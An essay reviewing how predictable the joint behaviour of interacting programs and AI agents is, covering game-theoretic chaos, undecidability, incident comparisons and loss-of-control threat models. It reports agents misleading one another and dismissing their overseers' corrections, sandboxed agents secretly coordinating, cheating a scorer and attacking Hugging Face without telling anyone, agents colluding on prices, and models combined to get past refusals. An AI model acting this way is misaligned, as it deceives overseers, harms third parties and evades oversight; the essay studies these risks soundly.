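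Researchers also tend to choose tasks in which agents get in one another's way. When Anthropic had 45 agents look for security flaws in 15 open-source projects and discuss their findings on a forum, they worked well together. In the parts of the code that were also searched by agents working separately, the two methods found about as many flaws for the same amount of computing. Only 12 flaws were found by both, so using both methods would have found more than using either alone. But the agents' searches didn't depend on one another, as tasks in most office work do.

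Coordination between agents can itself be a problem. Anderson reports in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* that OpenAI agents coordinated without permission during a security evaluation in 2026. He worries that many copies of a model could change their behaviour together if they all read the same website or work in the same collection of code. He recommends monitoring agents with a different model, ideally from another developer. The evidence on shared mistakes suggests that this would help less than one might hope, but using the same model to monitor the agents is probably worse.

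The AI Village, a project of the research group AI Digest, has run for much longer than the experiments and mixes models from several developers. It now has 27 agents, which work eight hours a day on goals that last one to three weeks. They share a group chat and have email and their own computers. The project isn't a controlled experiment, so it can't establish what causes a failure, but it shows that mixing models is not enough to prevent agents from misleading one another.

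In *What To Expect When You're Expecting (A World of Multi-Agent Systems)*, Kozobarich describes how the agents built a tool to help poor people find benefits and offered it to charities. Heifer International politely declined, probably with an automatic reply, which the agents recorded as evidence that their tool was useful. Each agent regularly summarises its memory, and the summaries tend to keep conclusions but lose the reasons for them. The claim grew as the agents kept using it. By the end, they were telling other organisations that Heifer's staff used the tool to check the eligibility of more than 100 million people.

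On another occasion, the agents spent a day looking for a document that did not exist. When the people in charge told them so, the agents thought the correction was an attempt to deceive them and pointed to their logs, which were evidence only that they had searched. In a history of the Village, one agent later praised the group for trusting its collective experience "over official pronouncements".

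## How far joint behaviour can be predicted

Investigators could explain most of the failures in the seven cases afterwards, but five things make such failures hard to predict: nobody has all the information, safe programs can be unsafe together, small errors can grow quickly, some questions are too hard for any computer, and a forecast can change the behaviour it describes. Missing information is mostly a practical problem. The other four involve limits on what can be predicted even in principle, but those limits apply to narrower questions than people usually mean when they say that no one can predict what interacting programs will do.

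### Missing information

To simulate a set of programs exactly, a forecaster needs their code, the data they receive and each program's current state, such as how many contracts a trading program holds. Usually no single party has all three. An exchange has every order but not the rules that produced it, and each trading firm knows only its own rules.

Better records or a legal duty to share them could remove much of this obstacle, but not all of it, because even someone with all the information has to suspect a problem before looking for it. Amazon owned all the programs behind its 2025 outage, and anyone could read what Wikipedia's Mathbot and FrescoBot were meant to do, yet nobody foresaw either failure.

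The current states are the hardest part to collect because they keep changing. If programs react within thousandths of a second, a complete snapshot is out of date before anyone can use it. AI agents are also hard to predict because they usually choose their words partly at random, so the same agent can act differently in two identical situations. A forecaster can still estimate the probability of each outcome by running the agents many times and counting the results.

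### Safe parts, unsafe whole

Suppose one office agent can read confidential files and another can email people outside the company. Neither can leak a file alone, but together they can. Spera (2026), in *Safety is Non-Compositional*, gives the smallest formal version of this problem. It has three capabilities, *u*, *v* and a forbidden one, *f*, and a single rule: whoever has both *u* and *v* also gets *f*. To find out what a set of capabilities leads to, one keeps adding whatever the rules allow until nothing new appears. The result is the closure of the set, written cl:

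cl({*u*}) = {*u*}

cl({*v*}) = {*v*}

cl({*u*, *v*}) = {*u*, *v*, *f*}

A set is safe if its closure contains nothing forbidden. An agent with only *u* and an agent with only *v* are therefore each safe alone, but not together.

Spera calls the counterexample "intentionally minimal" and grants that the mathematics is not new. Security researchers have known for decades that an attacker can combine harmless permissions into a dangerous one. The effect requires a rule with at least two preconditions. If every rule had only one, two agents together could reach only what at least one of them could reach alone, and vetting each agent separately would be enough.

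Testing every pair isn't enough either, because a rule may need three capabilities that three different agents have. A hundred agents make 161,700 groups of three. Instead of testing each group, a forecaster who knows all the rules can put all the agents' capabilities into one set and compute its closure once, which takes time roughly proportional to the length of the list of rules. The theorem therefore sets a limit in principle on vetting programs separately, but not on predicting what they can do together.

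The list is hard to get. Spera examined 900 recorded tasks from two public collections and found that 42.6% included a step that needed several capabilities at once. This suggests that rules requiring several capabilities are common, but it isn't evidence that many of them are dangerous. Nobody has a complete list of what agents that can write code, spend money and persuade people could do in combination.

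Recognising a minimal unsafe combination is computationally easy under the paper's own definitions, although the paper states that it is hard. The check requires computing the closure of the combination, then repeating this with each member left out in turn. Listing all such combinations can take very long, because there can be exponentially many.

The model also leaves out time and quantity. In it, an agent that gains a capability never loses it, and the order of events makes no difference. Amazon's outage depended on the order in which programs acted, and the booksellers' price spiral depended on the size of two multipliers, so a closure calculation would have found neither.

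### Small errors that grow

Even a forecaster who knows every rule the programs follow has to measure their starting state. In some systems, a tiny error in that measurement soon makes the forecast wrong.

Galla and Farmer (2011), in *Complex dynamics in learning complicated games*, simulated two players who learn from experience. Each player keeps a score for every possible action and updates all the scores after each round:

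new score = (1 − α) × old score + payoff the action would have earned on average against the other player's current choices

The player then chooses action *i*, whose score is *Q*ᵢ, with probability

*x*ᵢ = exp(*βQ*ᵢ) / Σₖ exp(*βQ*ₖ),

where the sum runs over all the player's actions.

*α* is the memory loss. If it is 0, every past round counts equally, and if it is 1, only the latest round counts. *β* is the intensity of choice, which determines how strongly a player favours the action with the highest score. If two actions have scores of 3 and 2, the player picks the higher-scoring one 50% of the time with a *β* of 0, 73% of the time with a *β* of 1, and more than 99% of the time with a *β* of 5.

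Galla and Farmer gave each player 50 actions and drew the payoffs at random, then kept them fixed. In some games the players settled on fixed probabilities for their actions, and in others the probabilities cycled. When players had long memories and one player's gain was not exactly the other's loss, the result was often chaos, in which the rules are fixed but tiny differences at the start grow exponentially. Although nothing was random once a game had begun, an action could be played often for a while and later have a probability as low as 10⁻⁷².

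An observer can sometimes forecast a chaotic system without knowing its rules by finding past moments that resemble the present one and checking what came next. This works if only a few quantities vary independently. In many of the simulated games, so many quantities varied independently that a close match would almost never occur in any reasonable amount of data.

Sanders, Galla and Farmer (2016), in *The prevalence of chaotic dynamics in games with many players*, extended the analysis to more players. They calculated when learning reliably leads to one stable outcome. If the payoffs of different players are unrelated and all payoffs are on a standard scale, *p* players settle down only if

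α/*β* > √(*e*(*p* − 1)),

where *e* is about 2.718. The threshold is about 1.6 for two players and 16 for a hundred. With a *β* of 0.01, two players settle down if they forget fast enough for a round to lose half its weight within about 42 rounds. A hundred players have to forget that much within about 4. As more players join, the region of reliable convergence shrinks towards zero.

Sanders and colleagues derived this result for players who compete or have unrelated interests, in games with a very large number of actions. They simulated at most five players with four actions each, because the payoff tables for larger games become enormous. Players with common interests did settle down, though with long memories they could end up at any of several outcomes. The researchers studied only one family of learning rules, but economists have found that it fits people's choices in simple games fairly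 well.

#### The forecast horizon

A simpler game shows how quickly a forecast can fail. In *Unpredictable Dynamics in Congestion Games*, Bielawski, Chotibut and colleagues (2022) analysed a large crowd that chooses between two routes in every round, using the same kind of learning rule. Each route gets slower as more people take it. Let *x* be the share of the crowd on the first route and *b* the share at which both routes cost the same, which is the equilibrium. Without memory loss, the next share *x*′ follows from

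*x*′/(1 − *x*′) = *x*/(1 − *x*) × exp(−*a*(*x* − *b*)).

The share of people using the first route falls when it is too high and rises when it is too low. The number *a* combines the size of the crowd with its intensity of choice. When *a* is large, the crowd overreacts, much as the AI agents in Ezaki and colleagues' experiment all rushed to the idle server at once.

The researchers found chaos with *b* at 40% and *a* at 35. If 20% of the crowd starts on the first route, the formula gives that route shares of about 20, 99.6, 0, 22, 99, 0, 15, 99.9, 0 and 54% in the first ten rounds. A forecaster who mistakenly put the starting share at 20.01% would still be almost right in the tenth round, with a forecast of 53%. By the twenty-second round, the forecast would be 47% and the true share 84%.

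In a chaotic system, a small initial error *ε* grows on average to about *ε* × exp(*λt*) after *t* rounds. The growth rate *λ* is called the Lyapunov exponent. The forecast becomes useless when the error reaches the largest size the forecaster can tolerate, Δ. Setting *ε* × exp(*λT*) equal to Δ and solving for *T* gives the forecast horizon:

*T* = (1/*λ*) × ln(Δ/*ε*)

In the example, an error of 0.01 percentage points grew to 37 points in 21 rounds, so *λ* is about 0.4. A forecaster who can tolerate an error of 10 points therefore has a horizon of ln(1000)/0.4, or about 17 rounds. Each thousandfold improvement in measurement adds only ln(1000)/*λ*, or about 17 more rounds. For the first such improvement, the forecaster would already have to count a crowd of ten million to the last person.

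How serious this is depends on how long a round lasts. A 35-round forecast covers five weeks if the programs update once a day, which is enough time to intervene, but only 35 milliseconds if they update every millisecond.

Chaos limits prediction even in principle, because no measurement is perfect, but only in chaotic systems and only beyond the forecast horizon. Many joint failures are not chaotic. The two booksellers' prices grew exponentially, but a small error in the starting price would have stayed the same percentage of the price. Anyone who knew both multipliers could have calculated the price weeks ahead.

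Bielawski and colleagues found that chaos can also give way to a cycle that repeats every two rounds if programs lose enough of their memory. In the example, this takes a loss of more than a third per round. But a predictable system isn't necessarily a good one. With a loss of one half, almost everyone takes the first route in one round and almost nobody does in the next.

### What computers cannot work out

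Even with perfect information, no program can predict the outcome of every such game, at least for an idealised kind of learning.

Andrade, Frongillo and Piliouras (2021) proved in *Learning in Matrix Games can be Arbitrarily Complex* that learning in simple-looking games can imitate nearly any smoothly changing system to any desired accuracy. They built a game in which learning traces the Lorenz attractor, the standard illustration of the butterfly effect. Their learning rule, replicator dynamics, makes an action more common at a rate that depends on how much better it does than the average action. This rule is closely related to the learning rule without memory loss.

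A year later, *No-Regret Learning in Games is Turing Complete* (Andrade, Frongillo and Piliouras, 2022) proved that this kind of learning can carry out any computation. The paper showed how to build a game whose starting point encodes a program for a Turing machine, an idealised computer with unlimited memory. The players' choices later enter a certain region if and only if that program eventually stops. Alan Turing had proved in 1936 that no method can tell for every program whether it will stop, so no method can tell for every starting point whether the players' choices will enter the region. Such questions are called undecidable. Whether players ever converge to an equilibrium is a question of the same type.

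The proof doesn't depend on any unproved assumption, but its setting is far from a real market. The players learn continuously instead of in rounds, and the researchers designed the payoffs for the proof. They estimate that the game might need about 10¹⁷ possible actions, though they expect the true number to be much lower. For learning in rounds, they showed only that a common algorithm can simulate a computation of limited length, and they left the unlimited case open. They also note that a particular game may be decidable.

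Real computers have limited memory, so a closed group of deterministic programs can be in only finitely many states. In principle, one could run a copy of the group until a state repeats and then know everything the group will ever do. This could take longer than the age of the universe, but the obstacle would be time rather than undecidability.

#### Hard to reach an equilibrium

A common way to avoid simulating every step is to assume the players will reach an equilibrium and calculate that instead. Computer scientists have strong reasons to think that no fast method can find an equilibrium in every game. In *On the Complexity of Learning Nash Equilibria*, Biggar, Papadimitriou and Piliouras (2026) asked whether players could still reach one by following a learning rule that is quick to compute at each step but may take any number of steps. In more than seventy years, nobody has found such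 a rule that works in every game.

Some rules always reach an equilibrium. The simplest is to pick one of the game's equilibria and move straight towards it. But Biggar and colleagues showed that computing a single step of this rule is as hard as computing the equilibrium itself. The direction of the step gives a line through the equilibrium, and there is a fast method for finding an equilibrium on a given line, so a fast way to compute the step would also give a fast way to compute the equilibrium.

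They proved similar results for a more complicated rule, which divides the possible choices into regions, and for any rule with a measure of progress that can be computed quickly. Each of the three results depends on a different unproved conjecture.

| No learning rule of this kind is quick to compute in every game | Conjecture it depends on |
|---|---|
| Moves straight to a chosen equilibrium | P ≠ PPAD |
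| Divides the choices into regions, each with its own equilibrium | NP ≠ RP |
| Has a quickly computable score that improves at every step | PPAD ≠ CLS |

These letters stand for classes of problems. P contains the problems that a computer can solve in a time that grows as a polynomial in their size. PPAD contains those that are no harder than finding an equilibrium, and CLS is a part of PPAD. NP contains problems whose solutions are quick to check, and RP contains those that a computer can solve quickly with the help of random choices. Most experts believe all three conjectures. No one yet knows whether any quick rule could always reach an equilibrium, and Biggar and colleagues showed that the usual style of proof is unlikely to settle the question.

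#### After the refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis

Such assumptions need checking because a major one recently turned out to be false. The Exponential Time Hypothesis held that a basic logic problem, 3-SAT, takes exponentially long to solve in the worst case. In October 2026 OpenAI's AI refuted it. Anthropic's *A 2ᵒ⁽ⁿ⁾ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) presents a separate refutation, which one of the company's internal Claude models found.

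Some results about games therefore lost their support. For example, Braverman, Ko and Weinstein had shown in *Approximating the best Nash Equilibrium* that a fast way to find a nearly best equilibrium would contradict the hypothesis. That contradiction is no longer a reason to think a fast way is impossible.

The limits described here do not depend on the hypothesis. Spera's counterexample is a direct calculation, and the work on chaos combines simulation with an approximate calculation from physics. Andrade and colleagues rely on Turing's theorem, and Biggar and colleagues rely on the three conjectures in the table. The refutation of the hypothesis does not settle those conjectures, because an algorithm can be faster than exponential and still be much too slow to count as quick.

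OpenAI's algorithm has also not made forecasting easier in practice. Szeider calculated in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that it tries every possibility unless the problem has at least 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and clauses, far more than any computer can store.

These results give reason not to assume that a group of programs is at or near an equilibrium. *Homological Barriers to Stable Learning of First-Order Nash Equilibria* (2026) also concludes that the existence of equilibria gives only limited insight into what learners do in the long run. But a forecaster wants to know what the programs will do, whether or not that is an equilibrium. Trading and pricing programs can only do what their computers have time to work out, so a forecaster could in principle run copies of them ahead of time, but would need all their code and data, and enough hardware to run the copies faster than the originals.

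### Forecasts that change behaviour

Unlike the weather, people and programs can react to forecasts of their own behaviour. In 1994 the economist W. Brian Arthur illustrated this with El Farol, a bar in Santa Fe. Each week, a hundred people decide separately whether to go. They enjoy the evening if fewer than 60 turn up; otherwise, they wish they had stayed at home. They can't consult one another and know only how many people came in earlier weeks.

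Suppose everyone trusts the same published forecast. If it is below 60, all hundred people go, and if it is 60 or more, nobody goes. Every possible forecast is therefore wrong, even if the forecaster knows everything about them and has a perfect computer.

Arthur then simulated people who made their own forecasts. Each had several rules of thumb, such as predicting the same attendance as last week or the average of the last four weeks, and used whichever had lately been most accurate. Attendance kept fluctuating, but its average settled close to 60. As soon as a rule began to work well for many people, they acted on it together and it stopped working.

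A less precise forecast can remain correct after it is published. If each of the 100 people decided at random, with a 60% chance of going, attendance would average 60, with a standard deviation of √(100 × 0.6 × 0.4), or about 5. A forecast that between 50 and 70 people will come would nearly always be correct, and publishing it would give people little reason to change their plans.

Precise public forecasts are sometimes possible too. In 1954 the economists Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, and separately Herbert Simon, showed that a correct forecast exists if people's response changes smoothly with the forecast. For example, if a forecast of *F* visitors leads 100 − *F* people to go, a forecast of 50 is correct. At El Farol the response jumps from 100 to 0 at a single point, so no forecast matches the attendance it produces.

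Identical programs, such as the agents in Ezaki and colleagues' experiment, are likely to produce such jumps because they all switch at the same point. People with different tastes, or programs with different settings, would switch at different points, so their combined response would be smoother. A public forecast may therefore work worse in a market where most participants run copies of one model.

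A forecaster can keep a forecast private, as a regulator might, so that people don't act on it and make it wrong. But a public forecast that turns out wrong for this reason may still have been useful. If a grid operator warned of a surge at two in the morning and the power companies then spread their switching times over the night, the warning would have prevented the surge.

### What can still be forecast

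The theorems about computation concern the worst case. They show that no method works for every game, but a method could still work for the games that companies' programs actually play.

This reply does not rule out chaos. Sanders and colleagues drew their games at random, so their results show that chaos is common, not just possible. But a market's rules and its participants' interests give it a structure that random games lack, and that structure can make its behaviour easier or harder to predict.

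In very small games, the structure is enough to predict the type of behaviour. Pangallo, Sanders and colleagues (2017), in *A taxonomy of learning dynamics in 2 × 2 games*, studied two players with two actions each. They found the following for players who respond quickly to experience:

- If one action is clearly better whatever the other player does, the players settle near the equilibrium.
- If both gain by making matching choices, they settle on one of two outcomes.
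- If one gains by matching and the other by differing, as in the game of matching pennies, they usually chase each other in a cycle or behave chaotically.

Players who respond very weakly to experience mostly choose at random in all these games. In Pangallo and colleagues' simple setting, a forecaster therefore needs only the payoffs and a rough idea of how fast the players react.

Studies of larger games also suggest that the general character of joint behaviour can be predicted, but not its details. Sanders and colleagues compare their aim to the use of the Reynolds number in engineering. From a few measurements, such as the speed of the water and the width of the pipe, an engineer can predict that a flow will be turbulent but not where each eddy will form. Similarly, even without the programs' code, memory loss, intensity of choice, the number of players and how far their interests conflict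 give a good indication of whether learning will settle down.

#### Stable averages

An average can be predictable even when the path is not. In the game with two routes, the reason is easy to see if the formula is written with logarithms. Let *L* be ln(*x*/(1 − *x*)), which rises and falls with the share on the first route. Then each round changes *L* by −*a*(*x* − *b*). Adding up the changes over *T* rounds and dividing by *aT* gives

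average of *x* − *b* = (*L* at the start − *L* at the end) / (*aT*).

*L* stays within fixed bounds, so the right-hand side shrinks towards zero as *T* grows. The average share therefore approaches the equilibrium of 40%, although the individual shares are chaotic. In the example, the average is already 43% after 12 rounds.

The same calculation doesn't work with memory loss. In the two-step cycle, the first route alternates between full and empty, so its average share is about 50%. Memory loss has made the path predictable but moved the average away from the equilibrium.

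A stable average may also be of little use to the people who run the system. If the first route can carry 60% of the crowd, an average of 40% is well within its capacity, but in the chaotic example almost everyone takes it at once about every third round. A planner therefore needs to know how often each level of crowding occurs. *Paradoxes of Game Theoretic Equilibria and Price of Anarchy* (2026) argues more generally that researchers should study such long-run statistics directly instead of relying on equilibria.

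#### Markets of random traders

Some features of real markets are so regular that very simple models reproduce them. In 1993 Dhananjay Gode and Shyam Sunder simulated markets in which programs named random prices. The only restriction was that no program could trade at a loss. On average these markets achieved well over 95% of the possible gains from trade, about as much as markets of human traders did under the same rules. Without the restriction, the programs often did much worse. Much of the efficiency therefore came from the rules of the market rather than the skill of the traders.

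Doyne Farmer, Paolo Patelli and Ilija Zovko tested a similar idea on real data in 2005. In their model, traders place and cancel orders at random, at rates the researchers measured for each of 11 stocks on the London Stock Exchange. The model explained 96% of the differences between stocks in the spread, the gap between the best buying and selling prices, and 76% of the differences in how quickly prices wandered from their starting point. A forecaster who knows how often traders place and cancel orders can thus tell a good deal about a stock's spread and how quickly its price moves, without knowing anyone's strategy.

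These models are strong evidence that some of the joint behaviour of interacting traders can be predicted, but weak evidence about crashes. Their random traders don't respond to one another's selling, so the models leave out the feedback loop that drove the flash crash. The models also need the order rates as an input, so they can't predict that half the buyers are about to leave.

#### Warning numbers and rates

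For loops of that kind, a forecaster can often calculate a warning number instead. Four of the earlier cases have such a number, and its critical value is 1 in each.

| Case | Warning number | Above 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Two repricing rules | Product of the two multipliers | Prices rise without limit |
| Worm | Infection rate divided by cleaning rate | The worm keeps spreading |
| Server with retries | Normal load × (1 + retries), divided by capacity | Overload can outlast its cause |
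| Sell program of May 2010 | 0.09 × (1 + resales per contract) | Sales speed up until something intervenes |

Calculating these numbers requires combining settings that usually belong to different owners, but it doesn't require their complete code. The numbers don't show when a failure will happen. A server can run for years in a state in which it could get stuck, and a surge that does no harm on one day can start a metastable failure on another.

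In the chaotic games studied by Galla and Farmer and by Sanders and colleagues, large changes in payoffs came in clusters separated by calm periods, as they do in financial markets. A forecaster who sees large changes can therefore expect more of them soon, but cannot tell which way they will go.

If enough similar events have happened, researchers can also estimate their rate. Seismologists can say roughly how often a region will have a strong earthquake, but not on which day. Johnson and colleagues counted an average of about 14 sudden price moves per trading day, and an exchange could plan for that number without explaining any single move.

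Failure rates are reliable only while the system stays much the same, and Flint and colleagues found that even a change in group size can matter for AI agents. There is hardly any data for estimating rates in very large groups of agents, and developers replace the models every few months. For now, a forecaster can name likely kinds of failure among AI agents and some conditions that favour them, but has little basis for saying how often these failures will occur.

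## Whether these failures amount to loss of human control

A failure that nobody could predict is less worrying if people can end it quickly and repair the damage. The two tables below compare the seven cases on these and other points, using one well-documented incident from each.

For AI agents, the tables use a real incident instead of an experiment. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit security flaws in software. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents in separate sandboxes (closed-off test environments) found a way to exchange messages and help one another cheat. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

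| Incident | Owners | Vetted? | Speed | What the owners did not foresee |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flash crash, 2010 | Thousands | Separately, if at all | Minutes | Resales by fast traders sped up a large sale |
| Book prices, 2011 | Two | Separately, if at all | One cycle a day | The multipliers had a product above 1 |
| Mathbot and FrescoBot, 2010–2012 | Two | Yes, one task at a time | A month or two per cycle | Each bot undid the other's formatting |
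| Wikidata overload, 2026 | Unknown number | No | Days | Wikimedia's own safeguards spread the problem |
| Morris worm, 1988 | One | No | Hours | Extra copies overloaded the machines |
| Amazon outage, 2025 | One | Yes, by AWS | Moments to start, hours to spread | A clean-up deleted addresses still in use |
| Hugging Face attack, 2026 | One | Still in testing | Days | Separate agents worked together |

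| Incident | Who stopped it, and how | Time to recover | Lasting harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flash crash | Probably the exchange, with a five-second pause | Under half an hour | Some investors' losses |
| Book prices | One seller, by resetting its price | About a day | None known |
| Mathbot and FrescoBot | A developer, by fixing the conflict | Two and a half years, mostly unnoticed | None known |
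| Wikidata overload | Wikimedia's engineers, by blocking scrapers | Several days | None known, though crawling still costs money |
| Morris worm | Researchers and administrators, machine by machine | Six days for most machines | Clean-up costs |
| Amazon outage | AWS's engineers, by repairing records and limiting work | 14½ hours | Customers' lost business |
| Hugging Face attack | Hugging Face, by cutting off the remaining agents | About two days, but longer at OpenAI | Exposed data |

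No owner intended these results, although Morris deliberately broke into other people's machines and some scraper operators ignored limits they knew about.

The claim that nobody predicted the outcome is mostly true, but it can obscure a simpler failure to monitor the systems. OpenAI did not know that its agents were hacking Hugging Face, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). MINT Research's *Agent Risks and Oversight* (2026) reports that OpenAI later said monitors that read the agents' reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. Those monitors were not running during the test.

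The claim that nobody could stop these failures has the least support, since every incident in the tables ended. But in four of the seven, the people who ended the incident did not own the programs that caused it. They ran the exchange, website or computers that the programs used or attacked. Some luck was also involved, as many of the July agents had stopped before Hugging Face acted, probably because an unrelated process had shut them down.

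Other examples from the same families would make recovery look slower. Nearly a million computers were still infected with Conficker after six years. German petrol stations' software may be keeping margins high, and nobody has stopped it.

By Chin and colleagues' definition, people lost control of some goal in each incident for as long as it lasted. Someone who reserves "loss of control" for AI that nobody can bring back under control would count none of them, except possibly the July attack. The more important disagreement is about what such failures could lead to.

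### Losing control by degrees

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) argues that an AI agent can do what its user wants and still contribute to a disaster. Even if no agent is smarter than a person, agents with the same goal may fail to coordinate, agents with different goals may end up in a conflict that a better deal would have avoided, and competitors may cooperate at other people's expense.

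In their simplest demonstration, the researchers trained one copy of GPT-3.5 on American driving rules, under which drivers pull over to the right for an ambulance, and another on Indian rules, under which they pull over to the left. Each copy learned a workable rule, but together they failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulations. Copies without this training failed in only 2.

Bariach and Law (2026), in *When AIs Become Unruly Swarms*, add a problem of incentives. In their example, the crews of a hundred fishing boats hear a radio warning about whales. Ninety boats turn back, and the ten that carry on come home with the only catch, so fewer may turn back next time. Law and reputation discourage people from behaving like the ten, but so far they do little to restrain AI agents.

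An advantage of this position is that it doesn't depend on a forecast about superintelligence, but it is weaker as a claim about the present. In February 2025, the Cooperative AI Foundation's *New Report* acknowledged that most of the dynamics Hammond and colleagues describe had not yet emerged, and Bariach and Law write about what agents will soon face. Showing that control is already shrinking would require evidence that, for a given amount of automation, failures are becoming more frequent or harder to end. The recovery times in the table, which cover 38 years, show no clear trend.

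### Drift without a crash

A gradual loss of control might involve no incident at all. In *What failure looks like*, Christiano (2019) notes that trial and error works best for goals that are easy to measure. For example, a police force can measure reported crime more easily than actual crime, and a powerful AI system might reduce reports by discouraging people from making them. People could fix such problems for a while by choosing better measures. Christiano fears that the arrangement would eventually become too complicated for people to correct, without a clear moment when everyone agreed that something had gone wrong.

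*What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes* (Critch, 2021) tells a story about companies that automate their management and then trade mostly with one another. Customers get cheap goods, so nobody can easily prove harm in court. By the time people realise that the companies' goals no longer match their own, they depend on the companies for basic needs. Critch compares the pressure to automate to a group walking to a restaurant. If one person wanders off, the others keep going, and it may be easier to persuade the whole group to change its plan than to hold one person back.

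A small calculation shows how undramatic this could look. Suppose firms that keep people in charge of major decisions have 90% of a market, as in the ratio of the fishing boats, and fully automated firms grow 10% faster each year. After *t* years the ratio of careful firms to automated ones is

9 / 1.1ᵗ.

Even if nobody makes a mistake, the careful firms' share falls over time. It drops only from 90% to 89% in the first year, but reaches 50% after 23 years and 7% after 50.

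*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that economies and governments serve people partly because they need them. Workers have received about 60% of US national income for more than a century, and consumer spending makes up about 70% of the economy. If machines did most of the work, a state that taxed AI companies' profits instead of its citizens' wages would have less reason to listen to its citizens. People might still be able to vote and boycott, but they would lose the bargaining power that makes leaders take them seriously.

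Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that such scenarios include the feedback that makes matters worse but leave out the feedback that would slow the process. People who are losing work or influence organise and fight back, and governments sometimes change course. He doesn't find this entirely reassuring, because the conflict could be very disruptive, even before advanced AI arrives.

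Competition also doesn't fully explain why firms would drift away from their owners' goals. A fully automated firm that served its shareholders faithfully could presumably compete as well as one that didn't. The drift therefore requires either AI systems that nobody has managed to align or shareholders who gain at other people's expense. German petrol stations may be an example of the latter, since margins rose without any crash and the owners had no reason to complain. But a 15% rise in margins is very far from the end of human influence. The seven cases can't show whether such a loss of control is likely, because people noticed them as failures, and the worry here is about changes that nobody recognises as failures.

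### Accidents that people learn from

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor take a calmer view in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They expect AI to change society over decades, as electricity did, because organisations are slow to trust new tools with important work. In their view, a system that often fails at minor jobs shouldn't get major ones, and a company that can't control its AI will usually lose money as a result. They still expect accidents, but think societies can limit the damage and improve their rules afterwards.

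In several cases, people made repairs without having to solve the general problem of prediction. US regulators introduced new circuit breakers after 2010, and AWS kept its address programs switched off until it had corrected the race condition. After trading pauses caused trouble of their own in August 2015, exchanges changed how they reopen trading.

People can learn from a failure only if someone notices it, has the power to act and wants to. These conditions were missing for the petrol stations, and Microsoft's fix did not help the many computers whose owners never installed it. Christiano raises a more awkward objection, that fixing small failures could prevent the medium-sized ones that would warn people of a large one. This is hard to test because a safe system and a dangerous one that people keep patching would both produce a run of small failures.

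Narayanan and Kapoor's argument also depends on how quickly the systems change. The US had years to study the flash crash before similar events occurred, whereas developers now replace AI models every few months. Lessons about shared infrastructure, such as how to pause trading on an exchange, should last longer than lessons about one model's behavior.

### Goals that outlast the failure

Some people think the important distinction is instead between software that merely breaks and systems that try to keep the power they have. Christiano argues this in the second half of his essay. Developers keep the AI systems that perform well in training. A system that sought influence would also perform well, since good performance is a way to get influence, so tests might not weed it out. Such systems would behave well until a war, disaster or cyberattack caused many automated systems to fail together.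 Christiano thinks this would differ from an ordinary accident because it would leave behind powerful systems that people probably couldn't remove.

AWS's Enactors, by contrast, did nothing to prevent engineers from turning them off. Conficker resisted outsiders' commands only because its author had built in that defence. Both cases differ from facing an opponent that adapts to each repair.

Systems without goals of their own could also cause a permanent loss if they did enough damage, whatever they did afterwards. Critch describes a scenario in which two countries each program their weapons to retaliate automatically against an attack. One country's detector malfunctions, and everyone dies. The Soviet Union built a partly similar system, known as Dead Hand, to guarantee a nuclear launch if its leaders were incapacitated.

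In *The AIs Are Not Going Rogue*, Archer and Suhendra (2026) doubt that today's agents have goals in the relevant sense. They call language models "plot extenders", which continue whatever story they are in and can't recognise when a plan has become absurd. They argue that a truly general intelligence would stop and question its instructions, so they see the July attack as a sign of AI's limited generality rather than a rebellion.

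The evidence from July only partly fits. MINT Research reports that some agents noted that the attack went beyond their instructions, and that one declined to join. But in about 1,300 transcripts, investigators found only three to six agents that considered telling a human, and none did. Agents could apparently recognise the problem and carry on anyway. However, Greenblatt found that they were mostly trying to fool their test's automatic scorer and rarely seemed motivated to deceive people. This is weak evidence of a lasting wish for power, though the motive may matter little to a victim of the attack.

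### Safety in numbers

Having many separate agents could also help people keep control. In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), the engineer K. Eric Drexler described advanced AI as a large collection of services with limited tasks, instead of one agent with plans for the world. One service could design a bridge, another could look for faults in the design, and people would decide whether to build it. No service would need much power, and people could replace one that failed.

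The obvious danger is that the services might collude. Drexler later argued that developers could prevent this by restricting communication and giving systems different designs, training data and objectives. Hammond and colleagues, who summarize his argument, reply that very few researchers have tested how well such schemes resist collusion.

Splitting abilities between models also doesn't always stop people from combining them. Hammond and colleagues describe an experiment by Jones and others in which a capable model refused harmful requests while a weaker one had few safeguards. Neither model alone produced the requested vulnerable code more than 3% of the time. When a person split the job between them, the two models together produced it 43% of the time.

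Competition between agents is not a reliable barrier either. MINT Research summarises a study in which 13 models ran competing vending-machine businesses for a simulated year. Their instructions did not mention collusion, but roughly 70 of the 2,583 emails they sent involved it. Although this is under 3% of the emails, two sellers can fix a price with a single agreement.

These results show that a group of agents can fail, but they don't show that a single powerful agent would be safer. In Paliskara and colleagues' experiments, one agent serving everyone usually did better than many, but if that agent had a bad goal, everyone would suffer. AWS is splitting its database into separate units for a similar reason. Drexler's argument is strongest when the parts really are different and people still decide how to combine them. Otherwise, power may be divided among machines while people keep none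 of it.

### Must complex systems fail?

In *Normal Accidents* (1984), the sociologist Charles Perrow argued that systems that are both complex and tightly coupled, such as nuclear power plants, will sooner or later have a serious accident however well people run them. In a complex system, parts affect one another in ways that operators don't expect and can't quickly see. If the system is also tightly coupled, operators have no time to work out what is happening. A university is complex but loosely coupled, so a problem in one department can usually wait, while a dam is tightly coupled but fairly simple.

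Perrow's main example was Three Mile Island, a nuclear plant in Pennsylvania where a valve stuck open in 1979 and let cooling water escape. A light in the control room showed only that the valve had received the signal to close, but operators took it to mean that the valve had closed. Perrow saw no easy remedy, because complexity requires people on the spot who are free to improvise, while tight coupling leaves no time for that and requires fixed rules. Extra safety devices create further interactions, as AWS's five reliability mechanisms did in 2025.

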